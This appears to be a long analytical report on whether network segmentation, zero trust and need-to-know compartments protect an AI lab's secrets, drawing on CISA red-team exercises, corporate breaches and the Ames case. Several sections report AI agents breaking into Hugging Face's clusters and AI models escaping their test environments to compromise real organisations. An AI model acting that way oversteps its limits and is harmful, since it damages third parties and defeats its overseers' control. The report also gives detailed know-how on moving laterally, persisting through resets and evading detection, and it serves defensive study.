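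An air gap removes the network connection altogether. Files enter and leave only when someone carries them, so an intruder can't operate the machine or copy its files remotely. Air gaps have failed when people carried in infected media. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, could spread on USB drives. Air gaps also don't stop an employee from carrying files out. Rose and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a resource has no network access and people use it only from a directly connected terminal. They judge it too restrictive in most cases because it could keep people from doing their work.

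### From Google's intranet to official guidance

Google made the best-known early attempt to run a large company this way, after a break-in. In January 2010 it announced that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China, detected the month before. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the resulting programme, Google responded by rethinking how employees and devices reach its internal applications.

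*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explains that Google no longer wanted to rely on a defended perimeter, so it decided to do without a privileged internal network and move its corporate applications to the internet. The resulting system, also called BeyondCorp, treats internal and external networks as equally untrusted and sorts access into tiers according to the user, the device and the device's condition (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google*). An engineer at headquarters goes through the same checks as one in a café. Google says that most of its employees use the system every day.

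BeyondCorp's web page rejects segmentation as the main way to protect sensitive resources. If every application checks every request, it should matter little which network the user is on. Official guidance has since combined the two approaches, and Rose and colleagues expect a full zero-trust system to include both identity-based rules and microsegmentation. Using both makes sense under an assumed breach, because some software flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Identity checks don't stop such an attack, but segmentation can prevent the attacker's machine from contacting the server.

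CISA's July 2025 microsegmentation guide is for federal civilian agencies, which the White House told in 2022 to isolate their systems from one another. It covers concepts and planning, and CISA promises a technical guide for implementers. The guide lists less lateral movement and better containment of insiders among the benefits but does not quantify them. CISA's newer zero-trust publications cover other subjects. One, issued in April with several other departments, is about industrial control equipment (CISA, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* describes another, from June, about replacing central internet gateways. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has also published a technical roadmap, *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026).

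The NSA guidelines are more detailed. They follow a Pentagon framework of 152 activities, 91 of which make up the "target" level. The NSA sorts these into a discovery phase of 14 activities, in which an organisation finds out what users, devices and data it has, and two building phases of 36 and 41. It released the two building phases on January 30, 2026. The activities include denying users and devices by default, moving privileged accounts into a managed system, and microsegmentation. The other 61 activities, for the "advanced" level, had no guidelines when the NSA opened a website for the series in May, though it said it would add future phases. The Pentagon plans to implement zero trust across the department by fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*.

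None of this guidance binds an AI lab, and the NSA says its own guidelines are neither mandatory nor a sequence that every organisation should follow. But its advice on where to begin suits a lab well, which is to identify the most critical data and systems, protect those first, and then secure every path that leads to them.

### Authorised thieves and captured identity systems

Zero trust lets through an authorised person who steals. If the researcher works for a foreign service, she passes every check, because she is who she claims to be, her laptop is healthy, and the other team has given her access to the store. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may still reach whatever their account allows. The lab can limit her permissions to fewer projects, and its logs may later show what she opened. But to stop her from taking the files she needs for her job, the lab would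 have to detect what she does with them after she opens them.

Zero trust also concentrates trust in the systems that make access decisions. No two resources can communicate unless the policy engine and policy administrator allow it, so whoever controls these components can grant access to any resource they govern. An employee who can edit the engine's rules has the same power, and so does anyone who steals that employee's account. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring these components and keeping an auditable log of every change. The log helps only if the intruder can't alter it, which is a reason to store it somewhere that the people who run these components don't control.

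The concentration also makes failures worse. If an attack or operating error prevents the gates from reaching the policy administrator, work can stop across the company. Organisations often keep emergency accounts for such failures, but these accounts bypass the normal checks, which gives an intruder another target.

A lab could give its most sensitive compartments a separate identity system. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that intruders compromise such a system at a rate of 2% a month. Over two years, they have a 38% chance of compromising a single system and opening every compartment. If two independent systems each protect half of the compartments, intruders have about a 15% chance of compromising both, but a 62% chance of compromising at least one. The expected number of opened compartments stays the same. Splitting is worthwhile if losing everything would be more than twice as bad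 as losing half, or if the lab can defend the smaller system better. The gain disappears if the same few administrators run both systems from the same laptops, because one stolen account could then open both.

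## Does segmentation stop a patient intruder or only slow it?

In published tests, internal boundaries have usually slowed skilled attackers and have stopped them in only a few places. The most detailed evidence comes from red teams, hackers who break into an organisation with its permission and imitate a real adversary. CISA runs such teams for US government agencies and infrastructure operators, and publishes accounts of some exercises. A red team knows what it did and can compare each step with what the defenders noticed, whereas investigators of a real breach have to reconstruct the intruder's actions.

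### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023, a CISA team attacked a large US federal civilian agency without warning its security staff. The attack was part of a SILENTSHIELD exercise, in which the team imitates a state's hackers over a long period and then helps the defenders fix what it found. CISA reports that nobody at the agency's security centre appeared to be investigating the attack until the team told them about it five months in.

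The agency's network had two main parts, one running the Solaris operating system and one running Windows. The team entered the Solaris part through an unpatched web server and eventually controlled that whole part. It could not enter the Windows part from there because it had no Windows credentials. It got those separately, by phishing an employee and then finding a file of old passwords on an open file share. Two privileged accounts in the file had kept the same passwords for over eight years. The team then took control of the whole Windows network, and later showed that it could cross between the two parts without anyone noticing.

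The boundary between Solaris and Windows delayed the team, but mainly because it lacked credentials. CISA found that the agency's internal servers could contact almost any other machine, whatever its purpose or location. It judged that a real adversary could probably have crossed the boundary without the phishing email, by guessing passwords for long enough or using credentials stolen elsewhere.

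Some smaller barriers also worked until the team found an exception. The agency's identity management system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, so the team used accounts that the agency had never enrolled in it. Some Solaris servers had a new password for an account the team had stolen, so the team got in with another account, which the agency used to log in to every server and scan it for security flaws. The agency also had administrators log in through different machines depending on their role, but some roles shared a machine. The team used a shared machine to take over the session of someone who administered the whole Windows network.

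The team also reached another organisation, because the agency's network trusted those of several partners. At the first partner, the team cracked a password, but the account had too few privileges to get any further there. That partner trusted a second one, where the team cracked an administrator's password and moved onto a machine. CISA says audits rarely test such paths, partly because the paths cross networks with different owners.

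The defenders had several chances to catch the team. Security software quarantined some of its tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. Because of a bug, one tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic over the network in an afternoon without raising an alarm. Solaris administrators noticed something odd and investigated for weeks, but the security centre did not know. The team saw them searching and reinstalled its software elsewhere. The agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so an intruder who stayed for five months could outlast the evidence of how he got in.

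### A tip-off at an infrastructure operator

CISA's later report *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise of about three months at an organization that operates critical infrastructure, in which the defenders fought back. A security product the red team had not known about blocked its phishing, so the team got in through a hidden remote-control script on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security test.

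The boundary between the operator's internet-facing servers and its internal network was weak. Both sides also used the same file store, which held the home directories of hundreds of users. The team found 61 private login keys there, and it collected keys for two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. The team spread to several internal servers within a week, and after about two weeks it controlled a server that verifies logins for the whole Windows network.

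The operator kept its most sensitive business systems in separate address ranges, but a single management server held a key that let the team into six of these systems, each in a different range. For an intruder with that key, the six ranges amounted to one boundary.

The team never reached the operator's industrial devices, which were on their own private network. It reached a database that receives the devices' readings and a screen that staff use to monitor them, but found no route to the devices. It also took over several administrators' workstations, hoping someone would carry one into a closed network, but never received a signal from inside such a network. The private network therefore kept the team out, but the team had only three months and was running short of time by the end.

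The defenders had help that no real intruder would give them. The team considered the web server flaw so dangerous that CISA reported it to the operator, whose staff then started hunting for intruders. Over several weeks, the staff cut off much of the team's access, until the team had working implants on only four machines and was spending much of its time rebuilding access. The staff also noticed someone using the management server's key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions.

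Then the organisers asked the defenders to watch the team without blocking it, so that the exercise could continue. Nobody knows whether the defenders would otherwise have evicted the team. They would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of other systems depended on. The team went unnoticed throughout on some older machines that had no monitoring software.

CISA (2023) also described an exercise at a large infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture". The team moved between several distant sites. A request for a second login factor kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could carry out a workable plan for getting into another. CISA says the organisation detected nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

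CISA chooses which exercises to publish, and it criticised the segmentation in both of the longer reports, so the exercises can't show how a well-divided network would have done. The team usually crossed a boundary by using something that both sides shared, such as an administrator's account, a file store or a trust relationship, and a lab should look for weak points there. The team didn't get into the industrial network because it found nothing shared that it could use.

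### Zero trust in the US military

The Pentagon has tested networks built for zero trust from the start, but the published results are less informative. One is Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for office work, which has more than 560,000 users. The Pentagon's zero-trust office tested it in the summer of 2023 and again in the spring of 2024, when the testers included Navy and Army units, the research organisation MITRE and Microsoft, whose cloud the service runs on. PEO Digital, the Navy's programme office for digital services, said Flank Speed had met all 91 of the Pentagon's target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. GovCIO Media's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed* also puts the total met at 151, while DefenseScoop reported that the service had met all 152.

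Thunderdome is a similar system from DISA, the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's shared network. About 1,500 people at three locations used the pilot version in their daily work, and DISA said afterwards that it had validated an improvement in security, HSToday reported. A Pentagon team later confirmed that Thunderdome met all 152 activities.

These scores show that the controls were in place and worked when tested. They don't measure how long an intruder could stay or how many systems he could reach. The tests were also purple-team exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together. In the version the Sixteenth Air Force describes, the two sides are in constant contact, and when they find a flaw, they fix it and immediately repeat the attack. This is a good way to repair a network, but defenders who know about each attack can't learn whether they would have noticed one they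 weren't told about.

Randy Resnick, the Pentagon's zero-trust chief, has called for longer attacks, with red teams "three weeks or a month on station", AFCEA reported. That would improve on a single attack, but it is still much shorter than the five months CISA's team spent inside the federal agency.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that an older system of regional security gateways could not help defenders withstand realistic attacks, and the Pentagon began replacing that system with a zero-trust design. In its assessments for fiscal year 2022, DOT&E observed that even partial zero trust could help military commands keep working through an attack if experienced, well-trained defenders supported it. It also said that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test against red teams that imitate foreign states.

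### When delay becomes a limit

On this evidence, boundaries may only delay an intruder who has unlimited time, because he will eventually find the forgotten password or the shared account. The federal agency's experience supports this. But the delay may still be enough, because the intruder has to do something at every boundary, such as log in to a new machine or use a stolen key, and each of these actions may expose him. The infrastructure operator's staff caught the misuse of a key once they were looking.

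Both readings can be right, depending on which happens first. Suppose an intruder crosses a given boundary at a rate of h per month, and the lab finds and evicts him at a rate of d per month. The chance that he crosses first is

h / (h + d)

If the intruder's rate of breaking through a boundary and the lab's rate of detecting him are both 5%, he has an even chance of getting through one boundary and a one-in-eight chance of getting through three in a row. More patience doesn't improve these odds, because it also gives the lab more time to find him. But if the detection rate is zero, as it nearly was at the federal agency, segmentation only delays him, and he is certain to get through eventually.

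The limit is less firm than this because an evicted state can break in again. If it runs five separate campaigns, each with a one-in-eight chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. The intruder may also gain by moving slowly. If he takes twice as long over each crossing but is four times harder to find in any given month, his chance of crossing a single boundary rises from one half to two thirds. CISA's team similarly made itself harder to find at the federal agency by varying its tools and accounts, so that the discovery of one would not expose the rest.

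Regular resets can also limit what an intruder reaches, even if the lab never finds him. They help much more when a weights file is behind several boundaries, because he then has to cross all of them between one reset and the next. If the file is behind only one boundary, quarterly resets don't change his chance of reaching it within two years, as calculated earlier.

Suppose he has to cross three boundaries in turn, at 5% a month each, and every reset sends him back to his original foothold. The number of crossings he has time for in t months follows a Poisson distribution with mean ht, so his chance of making at least three is

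1 − e^(−ht) × (1 + ht + (ht)²/2)

That comes to 12% over 24 months without resets. It is 0.05% over a single quarter and 0.4% over eight quarters with a reset after each. This calculation assumes that the three boundaries fail independently, unlike the infrastructure operator's six address ranges, which a single key opened.

### How AI-assisted attack changes the race

AI agents can speed up boundary crossings. The table shows the chance that an intruder gets through three boundaries within two years, at the original rate and at ten times that rate. The tenfold increase is illustrative, not measured.

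| The lab undoes crossings | 5% a month | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | Over 99% |
| Every quarter | 0.4% | 82% |
| Every month | 0.05% | 29% |
| Every nine days | 0.004% | 4% |

If an intruder moves ten times faster, a lab has to reset more than ten times as often to stay as safe as before. Resetting ten times as often returns his chance of success in each period between resets to what it was, but it also gives him ten times as many periods, so his overall chance is 4% instead of 0.4%. To get back to 0.4%, the lab would have to reset about every three days.

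How much speed helps an intruder depends on how the lab detects intruders. If the lab finds them through periodic reviews, so that the detection rate d stays at 5% a month, moving ten times faster raises an intruder's chance of getting through three boundaries from one in eight to three in four. If each crossing instead has an even chance of triggering an automatic block, the chance of getting through all three is one in eight at any speed.

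#### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well they attack simulated networks on their own. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets, and attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in testing published in May 2026. It also completed the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

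By August, the two best results on The Last Ones were 6 and 7 completions out of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it once in 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre. Kimi K3's developer planned to release the weights publicly, which would let anyone with the weights run the model without a company watching for misuse.

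Dividing the network into four subnets did not stop these models. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end. It therefore tests how well a model crosses boundaries when d in the calculation above is zero. Depth still seems to make attacks harder. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested AI agents on 1,148 simulated networks with 287 attack chains, found a substantial gap between the agents' performance in the early stages of an attack and their performance in sustaining a compromise across several machines.

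A patient intruder also benefits from better AI models while he waits. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that pace, the task length would double about five times during a two-year stay, so the intruder's tools may become able to cross a boundary that they couldn't cross when he arrived.

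#### Adding a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker with and without an AI defender that secured machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100% without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with one. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defensive arrangement reduced the success rate from 100% to zero.

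On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attack to a third of its earlier speed but did not stop it, and the attacker took over 45% fewer machines. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner on the same network, but it failed to replace compromised credentials and locked itself out. Early detection did not help because the model could not evict the attacker, who took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

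The tests on the networks of 6 and 30 machines lasted only 60 minutes, so a result of zero means the defender held out for an hour. Most of the researchers work for a security company or a provider of simulated networks, both of which have a commercial interest in the approach. In one arrangement they tested, a single defending agent has full control of every machine, so a lab that copied it would create another shared control system.

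#### A research platform and real attacks

In the test closest to an AI lab's situation, AISI staff used AI models over two weeks to attack a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains that, in the automated part of the test, an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. It succeeded by chaining five independent steps, gaining access to other users' work and data. One model found the path for less than £150.

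AISI's engineers said a routine review would probably have missed this path, and they have since closed it. A lab can use the same method, at very low cost, to find holes in its compartments before an intruder does. But it has to repeat the search whenever the platform changes, and an intruder already inside can run the same search.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real attackers who used its Claude models. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that the attackers used familiar techniques, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched devices, but that AI did much of the work that once required skilled teams. People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic selected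 the most notable cases it found, so the report shows what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

Several of the cases show how an intruder can survive a reset. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials in victims' systems to keep their access after the old ones were replaced. A Russian-speaking espionage group registered its own devices with its victims, which can defeat a check that only confirms a device is registered. A lone political hacker planted malicious code in a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let him back in. A lab that only changes its passwords each quarter would miss all three. It also has to remove accounts, keys and devices that nobody can vouch for, and rebuild its machines from copies the intruder could not have altered.

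The Russian-speaking group also had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild it until the products no longer did. This weakens detection based on known tools, an approach CISA had already criticised at the federal agency. An intruder with new tools still has to behave unusually to cross a boundary, and monitoring can detect that behaviour. In AISI's test, a basic alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other identities. Against an attacker who needs three hours to gain full control, such an alert is useful only if it cuts off access automatically or someone is on duty to act on it.

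## What happened to boundaries in real corporate breaches?

In real breaches, as in the red-team exercises, intruders have mostly crossed boundaries by using something both sides shared. In three of five well-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, this was a key, an application or a set of credentials. In the other two, the main boundary seems to have held, but the intruder still took valuable material because he had entered the part of the organisation where people did or discussed research.

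### One key for consumers and governments

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They had a stolen signing key, the secret that Microsoft's identity system uses to sign login tokens, so they could make their own tokens and didn't need anyone's password. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

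The boundary was between two identity systems, one for consumers and one for businesses and governments. The key belonged to the consumer system, so tokens signed with it should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft, at customers' request, had let software look up both systems' keys in one place, and had not properly updated the code that applications used to tell the keys apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted a consumer token for a government mailbox, and the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

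The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and the State Department alone lost about 60,000 emails. This was a tiny share of the mail the key could open, but no boundary explains why the group took so little. Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted against the risk of detection. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that segmentation worked, since the intruder may have taken everything it wanted.

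A reset would have stopped this attack. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff had to replace the consumer system's keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after this process led to a major outage in 2021. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the keys' age.

Nobody has established how the group got the key, although Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In the leading hypothesis, the key crossed a different boundary when staff moved a crash record containing it from a signing system on an isolated network to the corporate network, where the group had compromised an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft published this as the most probable explanation in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash record containing the key, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024.

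The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known access. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and had written its own alerts for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had that log. Microsoft invalidated the key nine days after the discovery, and the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

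### From a test account to executives' mail

Months later, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's own corporate email. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) says the group tried a small set of passwords on many accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment and had no second login factor. TechTarget reported that the group first used the account in November 2023.

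The test environment contained an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, iTnews reported. This made it a useful place to start, even though a test environment holds no real business data. Such applications can use permissions granted earlier to read data without anyone logging in again. The group took over the application, created more like it, and set up a user account that could grant these applications permissions in the corporate systems.

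Microsoft detected the group on January 12, 2024, about two months after it got in. The company said the group had accessed "a very small percentage" of corporate email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders. The percentage is a poor measure of the value of what the group read, since a few executives' mailboxes can contain most of a company's plans. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft said nearly two months later that the group had also got into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

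According to The Stack, Microsoft's first explanation gave little detail on how the group got from the test account to the corporate systems. Alex Stamos, who worked for the rival security company SentinelOne, said attackers had used the same flaws against other companies.

An AI lab could have the same problem if a forgotten program still has permissions in several compartments. To find such programs, the lab has to check what every application can access, including those nobody uses any more.

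### Three months in a research network

MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, had better results at its outer boundary. The intruder entered NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE uses for research and prototyping with partners. NERVE hosts a virtual development environment for all US military branches and their weapons systems, according to The Stack's *MITRE attack strikes a NERVE after Ivanti to VMware pivot*.

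The intruder entered MITRE's network through an Ivanti remote-access appliance, using two previously unknown flaws to bypass the second login factor. The Hacker News (2024) reported that MITRE first dated the activity to January 2024 but later found signs of compromise from late December 2023. Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024) reports that the intruder had access for three months.

Boundaries inside NERVE did little to stop the intruder. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how he used a compromised administrator account to take over the software that runs the network's virtual machines. This software was a shared control system, so whoever controlled it could reach every machine it ran. He also created virtual machines without registering them, so they did not appear in the administrators' inventory. These machines were connected to both the internet and the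 network's core administrative zones.

The intruder also changed a startup script so that his machines would restart whenever the physical server did. If MITRE had rebuilt every machine in its official inventory, it would have missed the intruder's. Crumpton and Clancy recommend comparing the inventory with the machines actually running, and turning on secure boot, which checks whether anyone has tampered with the startup process.

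MITRE (2024) said it had no indication that the intrusion affected its core enterprise network or its partners' systems. Origina's *Exploiting VMware*, a vendor's blog post, adds that the intruder spent about two months trying to move further and failed. If so, the boundary withstood real attempts to cross it, which is better evidence that it worked than if nobody had tried. But MITRE has acknowledged missing the intruder's move into the virtual machine software, so it could have missed other movements too.

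The boundary did not protect the research inside NERVE. The intruder had administrator control, collected credentials and sent data out. MITRE had to take NERVE offline, which interrupted its partners' work. It has since closed its investigation and blamed a Chinese state group, without specifying what the group took. After the breach, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, urged companies to adopt microsegmentation.

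The research cluster is an AI lab's equivalent of NERVE. A strong boundary between the cluster and the corporate network would keep an intruder in the cluster away from payroll and contracts, but the intruder would already have the research, so the lab needs boundaries within the cluster too.

### Design details in a staff forum

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is the closest of these cases to the problem of protecting algorithmic insights. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies. Two people familiar with the incident told the New York Times that he did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI (republished in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024).

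The boundary between the discussion forum and the production systems seems to have held, though it isn't known whether the hacker tried to cross it. He still got details of how OpenAI designed its technology. Neither source said how much he copied, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of the forum's contents he took.

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion but did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

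The result also says little about OpenAI's boundaries today, since the Hacktron researchers reached its main code repository in 2026.

### An AI intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a much faster intrusion in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI models carried out the intrusion. OpenAI contributed to the published post-mortem.

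Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began in the company's dataset-processing system, where a malicious dataset exploited two flaws to run code on one worker machine. The attacking AI agents then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and computing clusters, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. The nominal separation between clusters therefore offered little protection once the agents had working credentials for them.

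According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and other secrets, and a small set of source code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to benchmark problems and solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean, but the agents may never have tried to change any of these. A spy with the same access could have looked for different material.

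Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Dubach estimates that the campaign lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. The average over the whole campaign was roughly 160 actions an hour. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through security alerts. It has since improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

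Even a response within minutes may be too slow. Microsoft has linked an AI attack tool to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted remote-control scripts on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

### How long the intruders stayed

| Breach | Boundary | Did it hold? | Time inside | Who noticed |
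|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | Consumer logins from business logins | No: one key worked for both | About six weeks; date of key theft unknown | A customer |
| Midnight Blizzard | Test environment from corporate systems | No: an old application had access to both | About two months | Microsoft |
| MITRE | Research network from core network | Yes, by MITRE's account | About three months | MITRE |
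| OpenAI forum | Staff messaging from systems that build AI | Yes, reportedly | Not public | Not public |
| Hugging Face | One worker machine from internal clusters | No: collected credentials opened them | About two and a half days | Hugging Face |

The intruder with the longest known stay is not known to have crossed into the core network, while the one with the shortest entered several clusters. In these cases, a shared key or credential mattered more than how long the intruder stayed. But five breaches are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a random sample.

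### What the public record leaves out

Companies decide much of what the public learns about a breach. OpenAI's forum intrusion became public more than a year after it happened, and only because people talked to a newspaper. Microsoft knew for months that its explanation of a breach was wrong but didn't correct it, while customers relied on that explanation to judge their own risk.

First accounts also tended to understate the breach. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had accessed its data on June 21, but later logs moved the date back to June 6. Midnight Blizzard's access to source code became known after its access to email did. MITRE found that its intruder had arrived earlier than it first thought. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned only some internal datasets and credentials, though the agents had accessed more. A statement that a boundary held is most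 reliable after a long investigation with complete logs.

The public record leaves out breaches that nobody notices. According to The Record, Anthropic found in 2026 that its AI models had left their test environments and compromised real organisations in three incidents, which the organisations had not detected themselves. These breaches became public because Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's incident and disclosed what it found, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

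Published breaches can give a misleading picture of how often boundaries work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boundaries stop 40 of 100 intruders. Companies notice half of those 40, because failed attempts to cross set off alarms, but only a fifth of the 60 who get through. They then publish half of the noticed cases in which the boundary held and a quarter of those in which it failed. The public sees ten successes and three failures, so boundaries appear to work 77% of the time instead of 40%. The bias could also go the other way, because a breach that reaches a cabinet secretary's mail is harder to keep secret than one that a boundary contained.

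### Comparing losses across companies

A larger dataset would not solve these problems by itself. Companies that segment their networks well often also have more security staff, better logs and faster repairs, any of which could explain smaller losses in a breach. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had the right log and three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access. A study that recorded only whether each victim had segmented its network would miss both. But companies with the most valuable secrets may build the most boundaries and also attract the strongest attackers, so they could lose more than careless companies that no state targets, even if their boundaries work.

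A controlled test can avoid this by changing only the segmentation. Ankrah (2026), in a paper published by the security training organisation SANS, tested microsegmentation on a lab network of older corporate systems. Microsegmentation considerably reduced what machines could reach inside the network and sped up containment, with a manageable effect on performance. This supports the basic mechanism, but what an intruder can reach is not the same as what is lost, as the earlier example of 100 servers showed.

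Insurers have data on losses at many real companies, which lab tests can't provide. But insurers often rely on what customers report about their own security, and a company that says it has segmented its network may have anything from two zones to hundreds of compartments. Claims also arise from losses that companies notice, such as ransom payments or halted operations, and an intruder who copies research for two years may cause neither. Fewer ransomware claims among segmented companies would suggest that boundaries hinder lateral movement, but would not show how much a long-term intruder had collected.

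## How did Ames, Hanssen, Manning and Snowden get past need-to-know?

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden mostly used access their employers had given them. American intelligence agencies have used compartments for decades, and their worst insider cases have led to long official inquiries. After arresting Ames and Hanssen, investigators could question them, search their papers and work out much of what they had taken. Companies can rarely do this with a hacker, so the spy cases are better evidence than company hacks of what compartments keep from an intruder who stays for years.

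### How official compartments work

Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could cause. Disclosing confidential information could damage national security, disclosing secret information could seriously damage it, and disclosing top secret information could do "exceptionally grave" damage. To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance for its level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know what it contains. In practice, whoever holds the document usually judges that need, and may find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

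Compartments add a list of approved people to this judgement. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis. Agencies divide it into control systems, such as those for intercepted communications, satellite imagery and human sources, and some of these contain smaller compartments. Many compartments have a codeword, which staff mark on each document so that readers know which list applies but outsiders learn nothing about the subject. SCI is a separate restriction from the classification level, and some of it is only secret, although people often describe it as "above top secret".

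Staff call admission to a compartment "reading in". A manager explains why someone needs access, and a security officer approves the request, briefs the new member on the rules and adds their name to the access list. The member signs another agreement and normally reads the material only in a secured room or building. When the task ends, the officer "reads out" the member by giving a final briefing, having them sign a reminder that the duty of secrecy continues, and removing their name from the list. This ends new access but can't take back what the member has already read or copied.

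Special access programmes protect particularly sensitive matters, such as secret weapons and some military operations. Only a few senior officials can create one, and they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules aren't enough. Under the executive order, they must keep membership reasonably small. The government does not admit that some of these programmes exist.

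Compartments vary greatly in how many people they admit. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 1.4 million people with top secret clearances in 2012, and much of the workforce of several agencies has access to the compartment for intercepted communications. Far fewer people had access to the CIA's Soviet cases in the 1980s, but Ames was one of them.

### Ames: a job that covered every Soviet case

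In September 1983, the CIA made Ames head of its counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. He had to judge whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered any of them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), this meant he could get access to every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

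Such broad access is hard to avoid in counterintelligence. An officer who runs one source needs only that source's file, but an officer looking for a traitor has to compare many files. That work spans compartments, so whoever does it belongs on their access lists.

In April 1985, Ames offered the KGB information on two or three cases he believed it already controlled, and asked for $50,000. On June 13, after collecting the money, he handed over five to seven pounds of cables that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. At about 100 sheets to the pound, that was only 500 to 700 sheets. He had carried the cables out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing the CIA no longer inspected packages.

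By his own account, Ames told the KGB about more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases before his arrest in February 1994. The CIA lost almost all of its sources working against the Soviet Union, and ten of them were executed.

After the first losses, the CIA sharply limited who could learn about new Soviet sources in January 1986, and the new cases appeared to survive. In late 1987, it learned of three more arrests, but it had recruited all three sources before 1985. This suggests that the tighter compartments worked. However, Ames had left his Soviet work in October 1985 to study Italian, and he moved to Rome the following July, which could explain part of the improvement. It may not explain all of it, because his post in Rome again gave him the true identities of CIA agents.

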